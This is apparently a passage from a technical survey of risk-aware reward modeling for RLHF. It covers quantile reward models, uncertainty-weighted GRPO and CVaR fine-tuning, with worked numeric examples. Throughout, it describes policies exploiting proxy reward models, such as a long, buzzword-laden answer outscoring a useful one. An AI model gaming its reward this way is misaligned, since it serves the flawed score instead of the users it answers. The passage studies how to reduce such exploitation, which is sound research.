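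Fang and colleagues tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model against 3-billion-parameter proxy reward models trained on MultiPref. UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, supplied the gold score on 500 held-out prompts. The gold score stayed high throughout training when the proxy was a normal model trained with their two thresholds. It soon declined with an ordinary Bradley-Terry model trained on majority votes and with a normal model trained without thresholds, so predicting a mean and a variance did not prevent the decline by itself. They present these results as curves and do not quantify the difference.

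They describe scoring by a lower quantile only for best-of-n sampling, so the policies were probably trained on the mean. In the best-of-n test, which used up to 64 responses per prompt, scoring by lower quantiles selected responses with higher average gold scores. This is some evidence that the penalty catches errors, because there is no particular reason to expect that merely avoiding divisive responses would raise the average.

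The thresholds may have helped simply by adding information, rather than by improving the variances. The proxy was trained on labels that directly marked whether a response was good, middling or bad, while the baselines in this test learned only from comparisons. An ordinary reward model with the same extra labels might also have declined less. Fang and colleagues do not list the Bradley-Terry model trained on vote shares among those that declined quickly, which suggests that keeping minority votes may already prevent some of the decline.

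*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* uses a reward model that predicts quantiles, and the policy's reward is the median. Unlike methods that use a risk-averse score, it uses uncertainty, measured by the width of the predicted range, to determine how much each response influences training.

The paper applies this to group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the policy writes several responses to each prompt. A response's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, so one very high score can distort the advantages of the whole group. In the paper's example, a user asks for a brief, practical tip. A short, useful answer scores 8, but a long answer full of bold text and buzzwords scores 20, which raises the average of the four responses to 9. The useful answer then has an advantage of −0.15 and the long one +1.66, so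 training makes the useful answer less probable.

The method treats the width of each range as measurement noise and gives noisier responses less weight. In experiments on HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, the paper reports less exploitation of the reward model and better responses than with standard GRPO. Like RAPO, the method reduces the influence of an uncertain score, whether the score is above or below average. Training therefore lowers the probability of an uncertain, below-average response less than it otherwise would, whereas a risk-averse score would lower it further.

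This helps with the buzzword answer only if the reward model predicts a wide range for it. If the model has learned that long, heavily formatted answers are good, it may predict a high score and a narrow range. The range also depends on the spread of ratings in the training data, so a response that reliably divides people would have a wide range. The method would treat their disagreement as noise and learn less from that response.

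### CVaR over a policy's own responses

A policy can also be risky because it occasionally writes a terrible response. Fine-tuning with CVaR addresses this risk by maximizing the average score of the worst fraction $q$ of the policy's responses to a prompt:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\eta}\Big\{\eta-\frac1q\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\max(\eta-r(x,y),\,0)\big]\Big\}\Big].$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is a single score from a fixed reward model, and the probabilities come from the policy's distribution over responses. With ten responses per prompt and $q=20\%$, only about two affect the result, so training needs more samples for an equally clear signal.

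If a developer also subtracts the usual KL penalty, the exact solution for a given threshold $\eta$ is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\min\{r(x,y),\,\eta\}}{q\,\beta}\right).$$

Compared with ordinary training, differences between scores below the threshold count $1/q$ times as much, and differences above it do not count at all. Suppose a starting model writes responses that score −2, 2 and 5 with probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30%. At $\beta=4$ and $q=20\%$, the best threshold is 2, and the two objectives lead to these policies:

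| | Score −2 | Score 2 | Score 5 | Average | 20% CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20% | 50% | 30% | 2.10 | −2.00 |
| Ordinary training | 6.1% | 41.4% | 52.5% | 3.33 | 0.78 |
| CVaR training | 0.2% | 62.4% | 37.4% | 3.12 | 1.97 |

CVaR training nearly eliminates the worst responses but lowers average reward by 0.22 points. The trained model also produces fewer of the best responses, because a response that scores 5 contributes no more to the objective than one that scores 2.

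This trade-off is worthwhile only if the scores are right. Suppose the reward model misses a type of harm, and the responses that score 2 should have scored −2. The CVaR policy would then produce harmful responses 63% of the time, compared with 47% after ordinary training. The objective moves probability away from responses that the reward model scores low, so it cannot correct for scores that are wrongly high.

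Without a KL penalty, a policy that always writes the highest-scoring response maximizes both the average score and the CVaR at every $q$. If the reward model overrates that response, CVaR training favors it just as ordinary training does.

A developer can also count the KL penalty as part of each response's score before taking the worst fraction. In theory, this removes the difference between the two objectives. The ordinary optimal policy $\pi^*$ gives every response to a prompt the same penalized score:

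$$r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\beta\log\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y')/\beta}.$$

In the example, the penalized score is 2.76 for all three responses, so its CVaR is 2.76 at every $q$. No other policy can do better, because CVaR is never higher than the average and $\pi^*$ maximizes the average. A trained policy may still change with $q$, since training only approximates the exact solution, but any benefit would have to come from that approximation error.

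A risk-conditioned policy takes the risk level as an input, so a developer can make one model more or less cautious without retraining it. This is useful when the right level depends on the use, such as answering medical questions in one product and writing stories in another. But every level relies on the same reward scores, so choosing a more cautious level would not make an overrated response any less likely.
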